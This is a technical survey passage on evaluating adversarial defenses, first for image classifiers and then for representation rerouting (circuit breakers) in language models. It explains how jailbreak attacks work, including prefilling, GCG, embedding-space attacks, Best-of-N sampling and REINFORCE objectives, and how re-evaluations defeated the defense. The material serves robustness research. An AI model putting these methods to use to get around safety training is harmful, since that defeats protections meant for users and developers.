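$$\text{Targeted-DLR} = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\right)} .$$

Here $y$ is the correct class, $t$ is the target, and $z_{(1)}$, $z_{(3)}$ and $z_{(4)}$ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 8, the target 5, and the next two classes 2 and 0, the loss is $(5-8)/(8-1) \approx -0.43$. The denominator uses the average of $z_{(3)}$ and $z_{(4)}$ because with $z_{(3)}$ alone, the loss would be exactly $-1$ whenever the correct class ranked first and the target third, and its gradient would be zero.

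The second attack targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, one at a time. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square, uses 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of the 49 models without randomness. The reduction was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, the accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 points higher than in an evaluation that used 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

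Using a variety of attacks mattered. The targeted ratio attack brought accuracy to within 12 points of the best attack's result on every model, but each of the other three left it between 59 and 89 points higher on its worst model.

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, still uses it as the standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

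### Thirteen defenses and their adaptive evaluations

AutoAttack treats every defense alike, so it is not an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no defense papers included an adaptive evaluation in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did in 2020. They still circumvented thirteen defenses from recent machine learning conferences.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for this, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense without adjusting it for the new one. The developers of twelve of the defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the others did not reply.

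One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masks its gradients on purpose. It keeps the $k$ largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. If $k$ is 1 and a layer computes 3.0, 2.9 and 1.0, the output is 3.0, 0, 0, and the gradient for the second value is zero. If a tiny change to the image then raises that value to 3.1, the output becomes 0, 3.1, 0. The network's predictions therefore jump in ways that the gradient does not reflect.

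The developers reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues first read the evaluation, which had used attacks of 20 to 40 steps without restarts. Its strongest black-box test used attacks transferred from separately trained copies of the network, and it included no attack that queried the defended network without using its gradients.

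Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the gap between the top logits while moving away from an image in a random direction. Even within a 0.1% change to the image, the gap stayed nearly constant, then jumped to a new level and flattened again. Because the gradient measured only the slope of one small plateau, it gave no information about the next.

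This suggested measuring the slope over a wider area. The final attack estimated an average gradient around the current image,

$$g(x) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)}\left[\nabla_x L(x+\delta,y)\right],$$

from 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 8/255, the same size as the perturbation limit. The average depends much less on which plateau the image happens to be on. After 100 such steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one, so the defense had destroyed the benefit of adversarial training.

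AutoAttack had also exposed much of the problem on a different network with this defense. The network's accuracy fell from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%, mainly because of Square. The 18.5% was still an overestimate, since Square alone cut accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images when Croce and Hein gave it more queries and restarts.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own analysis. AI agents have since automated part of the work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the papers and code for published defenses. The best combination of agents broke 37% of the real implementations and 87% of simplified versions written as exercises. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised white-box attacks on language models, and these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

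### A defense that passed AutoAttack

"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) gives the network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and trains a small classifier on the hidden features at each of many layers. A rule called CrossMax combines the classifiers' predictions. It shifts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes the third-highest score for each class across the layers.

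The defense did well under AutoAttack without any adversarial training. Attacks on it also produced interpretable perturbations. For example, an attack aimed at "cat" that started from a blank image produced cat-like features. Adversarially trained networks often have this property, and it suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the defense's loss surface was full of spikes. It became much smoother when they fixed the random choices, so randomness was one obstacle to the attack. CrossMax was another, so they replaced it with a plain average, computed adversarial examples on that version, and transferred them to the real defense. The table shows accuracy at 8/255 as they added each improvement to the attack.

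| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transfer from the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging gradients over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further tuning and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Accuracy fell to about 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100 when each image faced the stronger of this attack and a similar one based on APGD. These figures come from only 100 test images, but the drop is far too large to be sampling error. Some robustness may remain. The perturbations really were interpretable, but that was poor evidence of robustness.

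The attack also needed checking. An earlier version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, and *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced this to a bug. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the limit of 8/255 to the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change could therefore reach 160/255, which is enough to turn any picture gray. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error, and their new PGD attack saves its images so that a separate program can check them against the original data.

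Fort also measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defense, and objected that some successful attacks had changed what people saw. A lecture audience mostly chose the same labels as the network, calling an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain. If a permitted change alters the picture's content, the network's new label is not an error. But the audience saw two images and chose from a short list of classes, so the demonstration doesn't show how often this happens.

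### A differentiable front end

The network that Boytsov and colleagues studied contains nothing that obviously blocks a gradient. They placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the denoiser adversarially for at most one pass through the data with a tiny learning rate. The denoiser barely changes the image, and it has a direct connection from input to output of the kind that usually helps gradients flow. They then made a randomized version that chooses among three such networks at each query. These are the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255:

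| Attack | One network | Random choice among three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| PGD with 50 steps and five restarts | 88% | 89% |
| Square | 1% | 74% |
| PGD with estimated slopes | 5% | 64% |
| PGD ignoring the denoiser's gradient | 0% | 3% |

The gradient-free check works on the single network, where Square does far better than PGD, a clear sign of masking. Random selection hides that sign, because a change in the score may then come from the selection rather than from Square's change to the image. AutoAttack's mode for randomized defenses contains only gradient attacks, so Boytsov and colleagues added Square to it, and accuracy under the combined attack was still 70%.

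The gap was even larger when the classifiers behind the denoisers had been adversarially trained with a small perturbation limit. The randomized version then had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack with Square, but 18.2% against adversarial examples that the researchers computed on the classifiers alone.

Raising the perturbation limit also exposed the masking, because accuracy under attack fell slowly and never reached zero, even when the attacker could change every pixel to any value. Random components have inflated other results too. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes how flawed gradients and tests with a single random run overstated the robustness of defenses that clean images with a diffusion model (a type of image generator).

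### What a pass establishes

A network's passing a check is informative only if a masked network would probably have failed it. To test whether an attack is strong enough, Zimmermann and colleagues replace the network's last layer and train the new one so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. An attack that fails to find one for some image is too weak. When Zhang and colleagues applied this test to the attack used in the original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the attack passed only 60% of the time. A perfect score would have been better evidence, but the attack might still fail on the real last layer.

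Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient. Some of the strongest defenses they knew, including adversarial training, did not satisfy every item, and they thought some completely ineffective defenses probably would. Athalye and colleagues also warn that their signs of gradient masking may not cover every case.

A failed check is evidence of masked gradients once the evaluator has ruled out bugs in the attack and random errors by the classifier. A passed check makes particular kinds of masking less likely, and it is stronger evidence when the attackers understood the defense and tried hard to break it. No set of passed checks proves robustness, because a proof must cover every permitted change and the checks cover only the searches that someone ran.

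## Representation rerouting: a loss on the hidden states of language models

Representation rerouting (RR) fine-tunes a language model so that harmful text no longer produces the same hidden states as before. Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed it in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), six years after adversarial logit pairing (ALP), hoping to protect models even against attacks that nobody had thought of during training. They argue for RR based on a weakness in how developers usually teach models to refuse.

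### Why the loss moved to hidden states

Refusal training uses examples or ratings to teach a model to turn down harmful requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this training mostly changes the first few tokens of the answer. Llama 2 7B Chat, which has had refusal training, began its answers to 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which has not, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%, so a model can appear safe just by learning to begin with a refusal.

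In a prefilling attack, an attacker writes the beginning of the answer and lets the model continue. As Qi and colleagues supplied more of a harmful answer, the attack success rate (ASR) of refusal-trained models rose from near zero to over 50%. They trace the problem to the training data, because people rarely write examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. A model that always opens with a refusal also gets almost no feedback on what it would write after a different opening.

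Zou and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of hidden states. The states that lead to harmful text are still in the model, and an attacker who gets past the refusal can reach them. Attacks take countless forms, but each one has to make the model write the harmful answer. If the hidden states behind that answer don't depend on the attack, a developer can disrupt them regardless of which attack was used. The training data then has to cover the kinds of harmful output, which is a much smaller task than covering every prompt that might elicit them. The model also writes its answer one token at a time, and the attacker has to keep control throughout, so each token is another chance to interrupt the answer.

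This argument depends on a given harmful answer always coming from much the same hidden states. If an attacker can get the answer from different states, a loss on the original ones may not help. Shallow refusal training is also not by itself a reason to use a loss on hidden states, because changing only the output data can help too. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, and this made several attacks less successful.

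### The algorithm

RR uses a frozen copy of the original model and a second copy with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices that modify the existing weights. Only the adapters change during training.

The method also uses two sets of text. The harmful set contains harmful requests and answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with a language model that had no refusal training. They removed examples that closely resembled the requests in their benchmark. The retain set contains text on which the model should keep behaving as before, including ordinary conversations and harmless requests that look dangerous. For Llama 3, which already refuses many requests, they added refusals to the retain set. They also included some harmful answers without their requests in the harmful set, because a request might trigger the model's refusal mechanism and hide the states they wanted to change.

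At each step, both copies read a batch from each set. Let $h_{\text{orig}}$ be a hidden state in the frozen copy and $h_{\text{new}}$ the corresponding state in the adapted copy. For harmful text $x_s$ and retained text $x_r$, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h_{\text{orig}}(x_s)\cdot h_{\text{new}}(x_s)}{\|h_{\text{orig}}(x_s)\|\,\|h_{\text{new}}(x_s)\|}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \left\|h_{\text{orig}}(x_r)-h_{\text{new}}(x_r)\right\|_2 .$$

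The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two states, and the ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. Training therefore rotates the new state away from the original until the two are at right angles. On retained text, training keeps the new state close to the original.

Suppose the original state is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. If the adapted model produces $(4, 3)$ for the same harmful text, the cosine, and therefore the loss, is $(12+12)/25 = 0.96$. If it produces $(-4, 3)$, both are $(-12+12)/25 = 0$. The loss is also zero for $(-3, -4)$, which points the opposite way, because the ReLU turns its cosine of $-1$ into zero. If the text belonged to the retain set, the loss would instead be the distance from the original state, which is about 1.4 for $(4, 3)$ and about 7.1 for $(-4, 3)$.

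The weights on the two losses shift over the $T$ training steps:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r .$$

For Llama 3, $\alpha$ is 10, so the weight on disrupting the harmful states falls from 10 at the start of training to 7.5 halfway through and 5 at the end, while the weight on keeping the other states in place rises from 0 to 2.5 and then 5.

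Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and put adapters in every layer from 0 to 20. The loss covered the user's text and the model's answer. Training ran for 150 steps with 16 examples per batch and took about 20 minutes on one GPU.

RR developed out of RMU, an earlier method for removing hazardous knowledge from a model. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes RMU as pushing the hidden states of unwanted text toward a target $c\mathbf{u}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ is a random vector of length 1 and $c$ is a constant. The target sets both the direction and the length of the new state. Zou and colleagues found that $c$ needed extensive tuning, and that a random target was unnecessary if the aim was only to make the state useless for its original purpose.

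### The loss compared with adversarial logit pairing

| | Adversarial logit pairing | Representation rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors compared | Logits of a clean image and its adversarial copy, in one model | Hidden states of one text, in the original and adapted models |
| Effect of training | Pulls them together | Pushes them apart on harmful text, keeps them together on retained text |
| Measure | Squared distance | Cosine on harmful text, distance on retained text |
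| Vectors that training can change | Both | Only the new state |
| Loss on the output | Cross-entropy with the correct label | None |
| Search for attacks during training | PGD on every batch | None |

Shrinking the vectors lowers ALP's loss but not the rerouting loss. Dividing the new state $(4, 3)$ by ten leaves the cosine at 0.96, because the cosine does not depend on length. The rerouting loss also compares the new state with a frozen original, whereas ALP compares two vectors that can shrink together.

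The retain loss looks more like the ALP penalty, since both are distances that training reduces. But ALP compares the model's outputs on an image and an altered copy of it, while the retain loss compares two versions of the model on the same text. The retain loss preserves the model's ordinary behavior but does not directly make that behavior more stable under attack.

ALP also trains the model toward a correct output, the image's label, while RR has no target output for harmful text. The adapted model may therefore refuse, write nonsense or stop. Zou and colleagues considered steering harmful states toward a refusal or toward the token that ends an answer, but left this to future work.

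RR's training data contains harmful text but no attacks optimized against the model being trained. This is a large part of why RR takes so little compute, although training from scratch on ImageNet, as Kannan and colleagues did, would take far longer than a brief fine-tuning run in any case. It also means that training never has to counter attempts to restore the harmful answer.

### What the loss leaves free

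For a two-dimensional state such as $(3, 4)$, only two directions are perpendicular to it. The hidden states of Llama 3 8B have 4,096 entries, so the perpendicular directions span 4,095 dimensions. The loss is zero for every direction 90 degrees or more from the original, so it does not require the hidden states of different harmful texts to end up in the same place.

The loss also does not constrain the length of the new state, so $(-4, 3)$ and $(-40, 30)$ both have zero loss. Zou and colleagues did not control the length during training, but they observed that it often increased greatly once the circuit breaker took effect. When they prefilled the beginning of instructions for making a bomb, the states at layer 20 became much longer, while those at layer 10 did not grow significantly. The cosines changed before the model generated any text.

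In another test, they prefilled the start of an answer on how to make a drug, with hyphens between the letters of the drug's name. Mistral 7B began to continue the text, then broke down into meaningless repetition. The cosines, which the loss controls, fell only slightly, but the length of the later layers' states, which the loss ignores, grew much more. The length may matter because each layer adds its result to the state it receives, so later layers can do little to change a very long state. This effect of length would be a side effect of the training, and the loss doesn't guarantee it for other inputs.

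The loss doesn't constrain the other layers either. Layers above 20 have no adapters, so they are unchanged from the original model. They presumably produce nonsense because they receive states unlike any they learned to process.

Finally, the loss applies only to states that the training text produces. Zou and colleagues tested how well RR generalizes by training Mistral models on one category of harm at a time and measuring the ASR on all six categories, averaged over six tests. A model trained only on chemical and biological harm had an ASR of 0.4% in that category but 41.4% for illegal activities. One trained only on cybercrime had an ASR of 3.8% in its own category and 27.4% for illegal activities. Training on the broadest category, general harm, kept the ASR at or below 4.2% in every category. RR therefore generalizes beyond its training examples, but how far depends on the training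 text.

Later methods add terms for some of these freedoms. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, use the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|v_s\|_2 - \alpha\|v_u\|_2 - \beta\,\mathrm{cos\_sim}(A_u) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

Here $v_s$ is the change in the hidden states on safe text, which training keeps small, and $v_u$ is the change on unsafe text, which training makes large. The KL term keeps the output probabilities on safe text close to the original ones. The third term is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of states in $A_u$, which come from harmful requests followed by either harmful answers or refusals. Training increases this similarity to draw the harmful states toward a common, refusal-like direction, so that the model refuses consistently instead of giving random answers.

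This determines the new state's direction but not its length, and the second term rewards longer states without limit. With an original state of $(3, 4)$, moving the new one from $(-4, 3)$ to $(-40, 30)$ increases the distance from about 7 to about 50, while the rerouting loss would stay the same. Yousefpour and colleagues report up to a 95% reduction in attack success rate, and better overall results than representation rerouting.

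### Results on HarmBench

Zou and colleagues evaluated RR with HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. They applied RR to the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. A language model classified each answer as harmful or harmless, and they checked its classifications by hand. They also tested R2D2, an adversarially trained version of Mistral from the paper that introduced HarmBench.

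The attacks range from hand-written jailbreaks to direct changes to the model's hidden states. AutoDAN and TAP-Transfer generate jailbreak prompts automatically, and PAIR uses a language model to revise a prompt until it works. GCG uses gradients to choose a string of tokens to append to the request. The figures are ASRs in percent.

| Attack | Mistral | R2D2 | Mistral with RR | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with RR |
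|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| TAP-Transfer | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Translation into other languages | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
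| Embedding-space attack | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Changes to hidden states | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

The prefilling results support the original argument. Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 12.4% of plain requests but to 84.9% when the attacker wrote a short, agreeable opening for its answer. RR reduced the second figure to 3.3%. A model that had only learned to begin with a refusal could not have achieved this. However, the openings were generic phrases like "Sure, here's a message", and Zou and colleagues note that an opening containing some of the harmful content can work better.

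The embedding-space attack is the closest equivalent to PGD on images. A language model converts each token into a vector before processing it. The attack appends extra vectors to the request and adjusts them by following the gradient. These vectors don't have to correspond to real tokens, so the attack avoids the difficulty of searching over words. It requires access to the weights, and Zou and colleagues consider it unrealistically strong as a threat model. It was the most successful attack on Llama 3 with RR and the third most successful on Mistral with RR. Later researchers attacked the same models in embedding space with far greater success.

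In the last attack in the table, the attacker records hidden states for pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, finds the main direction in which they differ, and adds that direction to the states in ten of the model's layers. Like RR, this attack changes hidden states, but it was not designed to undo RR.

GCG and the embedding-space attack both maximize the probability of an agreeable opening. This objective suits a model whose safety depends on its first few tokens, but a rerouted model may begin agreeably and then write nonsense, which is useless to the attacker. Tramèr and colleagues would call this loss inconsistent, since higher values do not always mean a stronger attack. The low success rates may therefore partly reflect the choice of objective.

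The averages also understate the risk from an attacker who can choose the method. The average for Llama 3 with RR is 3.8%, but the embedding-space attack alone succeeds 9.6% of the time, and trying all the attacks in turn would succeed at least that often. Mistral's average includes requests made without any attack, 57.8% of which the original model answered harmfully, so some of the improvement comes from ordinary refusal training that the model had lacked.

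R2D2 was trained against GCG. RR was trained without any attacks, although the researchers chose its settings using attacks from HarmBench's validation set. GCG succeeded less often against R2D2 than against Mistral with RR, but most of the other attacks succeeded much more often against R2D2. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial training generalizes poorly to new attacks. But R2D2 and RR also used different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the hidden-state loss.

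They also built a model called Cygnet, which combines RR with other methods of controlling hidden states. Its ASR was 7.9% under the embedding-space attack and zero under all the other attacks.

### Images and actions

For a more direct comparison with image defenses, Zou and colleagues applied RR to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that reads both images and text. They changed the language part but not the image encoder. Then they ran PGD on the images for 1,000 steps, with perturbations of up to 32/255, to make the model begin its answer by agreeing to the request. They used 133 harmful requests paired with images and judged the answers by hand.

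| Model | ASR without attack | ASR under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.4% | 91.0% |
| Original with a safety instruction | 12.0% | 96.2% |
| With RR | 2.3% | 14.3% |

The safety instruction worked well without an attack but gave no protection under attack, while RR kept most of its effect. The attack used 100 times as many steps and twice the perturbation limit of the original ALP evaluation, so this evaluation did not repeat ALP's most obvious mistake. But like the text attacks, the attack had the weakness of optimizing only for the beginning of the answer.

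Zou and colleagues claim robustness for RR only against attempts to get harmful content, and only in single-turn conversations. RR does not solve the problem that ALP was meant to solve. They acknowledge that an attacker could still make the model label a cat as a dog, since neither label is harmful and RR is meant to interrupt only harmful output.

In tests, RR also made Llama 3 less likely to take harmful actions, such as sending a fraudulent email. Without RR, the model complied with 58% of 100 harmful requests, and with 82% when the attacker forced it to begin its response with a particular function call. RR reduced these figures to 8% and 14%. The model's score on a test of ordinary function calling rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

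### The cost to ordinary use

The retain loss largely preserved the models' capabilities. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following with a maximum score of 10, Mistral fell from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama 3 from 8.05 to 8.00. Average scores on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests stayed at 65.4 for Mistral and fell from 68.8 to 68.3 for Llama 3. R2D2 scored 6.00 on MT-Bench.

Refusals of harmless requests increased more noticeably. On 500 such requests from real users, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6%.

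Refusals increase more for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted RR to attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation. On Llama 3, the adapted RR reduced the success rate of one such attack from 58.5% to 16.5%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 8.0% to 36.0% on one benchmark and from 13.7% to 52.0% on another. A question about the health effects of a drug, for example, produces hidden states close to those for harmful drug questions, so disrupting the harmful states can also disrupt the harmless ones.

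Lu and colleagues added a loss that pushes the states for refusals away from the original states for borderline but harmless text. They expect most harmful states to move toward the refusal states during training, so the loss should also separate harmful states from borderline ones. With this loss, the attack's success rate stayed at 16.5%, while the two refusal rates fell to 8.0% and 28.7%. At least some of the extra refusals in their version of RR therefore did not protect against that attack.

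### How much depends on the cosine loss

Zou and colleagues compared their cosine loss with several alternatives. On Llama 3, RMU's loss did not converge. A loss that pushed the states toward a new random direction at each step converged only if all the entries of the random vector were positive. Its attack success rate, averaged over six tests that did not include the embedding-space attack, was 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss.

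The ranking was different on Mistral, where RMU's loss had an average ASR of 2.8%, the random-direction loss 6.1%, and the cosine loss 7.0%. The cosine loss scored highest on MT-Bench, at 7.5, compared with 7.4 for the random-direction loss and 7.1 for RMU's loss. Its advantage is that it trains reliably and does little damage to the model's abilities. These tests don't show that it is the most robust choice, and the paper gives no error bars.

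The choice of text had effects of a similar size. Llama 3's average ASR was 2.5% with the added text that gets past the refusal mechanism and 5.8% without it. Leaving refusals out of the retain set reduced the ASR to 0.6% but also lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.0 to 7.7.

To test whether changing the hidden states was necessary, Zou and colleagues used the same two sets of text to train probes, small classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input, to detect harmful content. If a probe flagged any token, the system replaced the answer with a refusal. They set the probe's threshold so that the system refused about as many harmless requests as the rerouted model did.

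Over five tests, the original models had an average ASR of 80.6% for Mistral and 32.6% for Llama 3. The better of two probes reduced this to 14.3% and 6.8%, and RR reduced it to 11.2% and 3.1%. The probe thus gave much of the protection without changing the model, which suggests that the training text and the decision to check every token explain much of RR's success. However, the attackers did not know about the probe, and Zou and colleagues expected that an attack aimed at it could defeat it.

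## Re-evaluations of representation rerouting

Zou and colleagues published their code and rerouted models in 2024, and other researchers soon attacked the models with far more success than the original evaluation had reported. That evaluation overstated robustness because its embedding-space attack searched badly, its gradient attacks aimed at a reply that is a poor proxy for harmful behavior, and it left out whole kinds of attack. Attacks that succeed through a better search or a better objective directly refute a robustness figure, because the threat model stays the same, but a new kind of attack may fall outside the original claim.

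### A better search in embedding space

In 2024, Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler examined the embedding-space attack that Zou and colleagues had used and found that its success depended heavily on the learning rate $\eta$, the number that scales each step. The attack updated its extra vectors $v$ by plain gradient descent, which makes each step proportional to the gradient $g$:

$$v \leftarrow v - \eta\, g .$$

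If the entries of the gradient are about 0.01 for one request and 0.0001 for another, the same learning rate moves the vectors a hundred times as far for the first request, so a rate that suits one will be wrong for the other. Schwinn and Geisler used only the sign of each entry, as PGD does on images, so the step length does not depend on the gradient's size. They also changed the search's starting vectors, and they did not tune any settings. Neither change needed extra computation.

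| Embedding-space attack | Mistral with RR | Llama 3 with RR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, counting any of 20 generations | 100% | 100% |

The better search alone raised the success rate by about 42 points on each model. The rerouted models' gradients were therefore useful for finding harmful answers, but the original attack had used them poorly.

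The last row uses a looser criterion, under which the attack succeeds on a request if any of 20 generated answers is harmful. If each answer has a 14% chance of being harmful, the attack succeeds about 95% of the time, so a 100% success rate on this criterion does not mean that every answer is harmful.

Attacks also succeeded 100% of the time on models without rerouting under the looser criterion, so that criterion can't show whether rerouting helps. The single-generation figures are more informative. The original, weaker attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on Llama 3 without rerouting, and the improved attack would presumably do at least as well. The improved attack succeeded 51.7% of the time on the rerouted model, which suggests that rerouting still blocked a substantial share of attacks, though far fewer than the original 9.6% success rate implied.

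Schwinn and Geisler consider this threat model relevant mainly to open-weight models, which anyone can download. For other models, they recommend the attack as a sanity check, because it can reveal harmful behavior that a text attack missed. But a successful attack in embedding space does not prove that some text input would have the same effect.

### Counting more than one answer

The looser criterion, which counts an attack as successful if any of 20 answers is harmful, is reasonable for an attacker who can recognize the harmful one, but less so for someone who wants technical instructions and can't tell which answer is correct.

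Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, put the two criteria on a common scale by giving each attack a fixed amount of computation. An attacker can use it to improve the prompt or to generate more answers to the prompts already found. Most existing attacks use almost all of it on the prompt. GCG, for example, uses less than 0.01% of its computation to generate the one answer that is judged.

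Beyer and colleagues ran five attacks on four models, including Llama 3 with circuit breakers. They sampled answers and scored them with a judge designed to produce few false positives. With the same amount of computation, sampling more answers raised success rates by up to 37 points, and some attacks matched their earlier success with a hundredth of the computation. The models' safety ranking could also change, so scoring only the single most likely answer can mislead even when the goal is just to compare models.

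The Best-of-N attack also relies on repeated attempts. It generates thousands of random variations of a harmful prompt and collects one answer to each. Its success rate rises in a regular way with the number of attempts. A defense may lower the starting rate without changing this growth, in which case an attacker only needs more attempts. Hughes, one of the researchers behind the attack, observed that circuit breaking also changed the growth "a bit" compared with ordinary Llama 3. This is modest evidence for rerouting, since adversarial training against another attack had lowered only the starting rate.

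### A reply that is easy to measure but beside the point

Both GCG and the embedding-space attack search for an input $x$ that maximizes the probability of a fixed reply $y^*$, usually an agreeable opening:

$$\max_x P(y^* \mid x).$$

This objective is convenient because the attacker can compute its gradient without generating or judging any answers. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) explain in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* why it is a poor proxy for harmful output. In one of their tests on Google's Gemma model, GCG nearly achieved the objective, making the agreeable opening more than 60% likely, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly.

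The attack can also fail in the opposite way. A model may give a harmful answer that begins differently from the fixed reply, perhaps even with a refusal, but the objective does not count this as a success. The fixed reply may also be unnatural for the particular model, in which case the search effort goes into making an unlikely sentence likely.

Geisler and colleagues instead maximize the expected harmfulness of whatever the model writes:

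$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(y)\right].$$

The reward $R(y)$ comes from a language model that judges answers, and runs from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. To estimate the gradient, they use REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning. The attack generates $K$ answers, judges them, and computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[R(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(y_j)\Big]\nabla_x \log P(y_i \mid x).$$

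The bracket subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward. If one of four answers is harmful and has a reward of 1, and the others are harmless and have rewards of 0, the harmful answer's weight is $1 - 0 = 1$ and each harmless answer's weight is $0 - 1/3 = -1/3$. The next change to the prompt should make the harmful answer more likely and the harmless ones less likely. If all four are harmless, the weights are zero and give the search no direction, so Geisler and colleagues add a small constant that moves the search away from all the current answers.

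Purely random answers would rarely be harmful early in the search, so the method uses up to four chosen answers: a seed answer such as the usual agreeable opening, a random answer, the model's most likely answer, and the most likely harmful answer found so far. On ordinary Llama 3, including the harmful answer raised the success rate from 34% to 56%, and adding the model's most likely answer raised it to 73%.

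Applied to GCG with its other settings unchanged, the new objective had these success rates on requests from HarmBench:

| Objective | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed agreeable reply | 35% | 2% |
| REINFORCE | 73% | 23% |
| REINFORCE with better seed answers | not tested | 50% of a selected subset |

The rise from 2% to 23% is the clearest measure of how much vulnerability the fixed reply had hidden, because the requests, search algorithm and criterion for success were the same. This attack had a 73% success rate against ordinary Llama 3, so rerouting still prevented about two thirds of the successes.

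The 50% figure covers only requests for which an attack on ordinary Llama 3 had succeeded. Geisler and colleagues seeded their attack with harmful answers they had already obtained from that model. If these requests are the 73% in the table, half of them amount to about 37% of all requests. The paper's abstract compares 2% with 50%, but the two figures come from different sets of requests.

The better seed probably gives the search a more useful direction. In another experiment, Geisler and colleagues kept the old objective but replaced the generic opening with ones chosen for the particular model. This attack succeeded 14% of the time against circuit breakers, so a better target helps even when the reply is fixed, but it helps less than judging the whole answer does.

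The evaluation may overstate the attack's effectiveness in two ways. The same judge was used to guide the GCG search and to score its results, so the search may have found answers that exploit the judge's mistakes, although Geisler and colleagues looked at random examples and saw no systematic problem. The rerouted model also often began to stutter late in its answers, which may make some of the successes less useful to an attacker.

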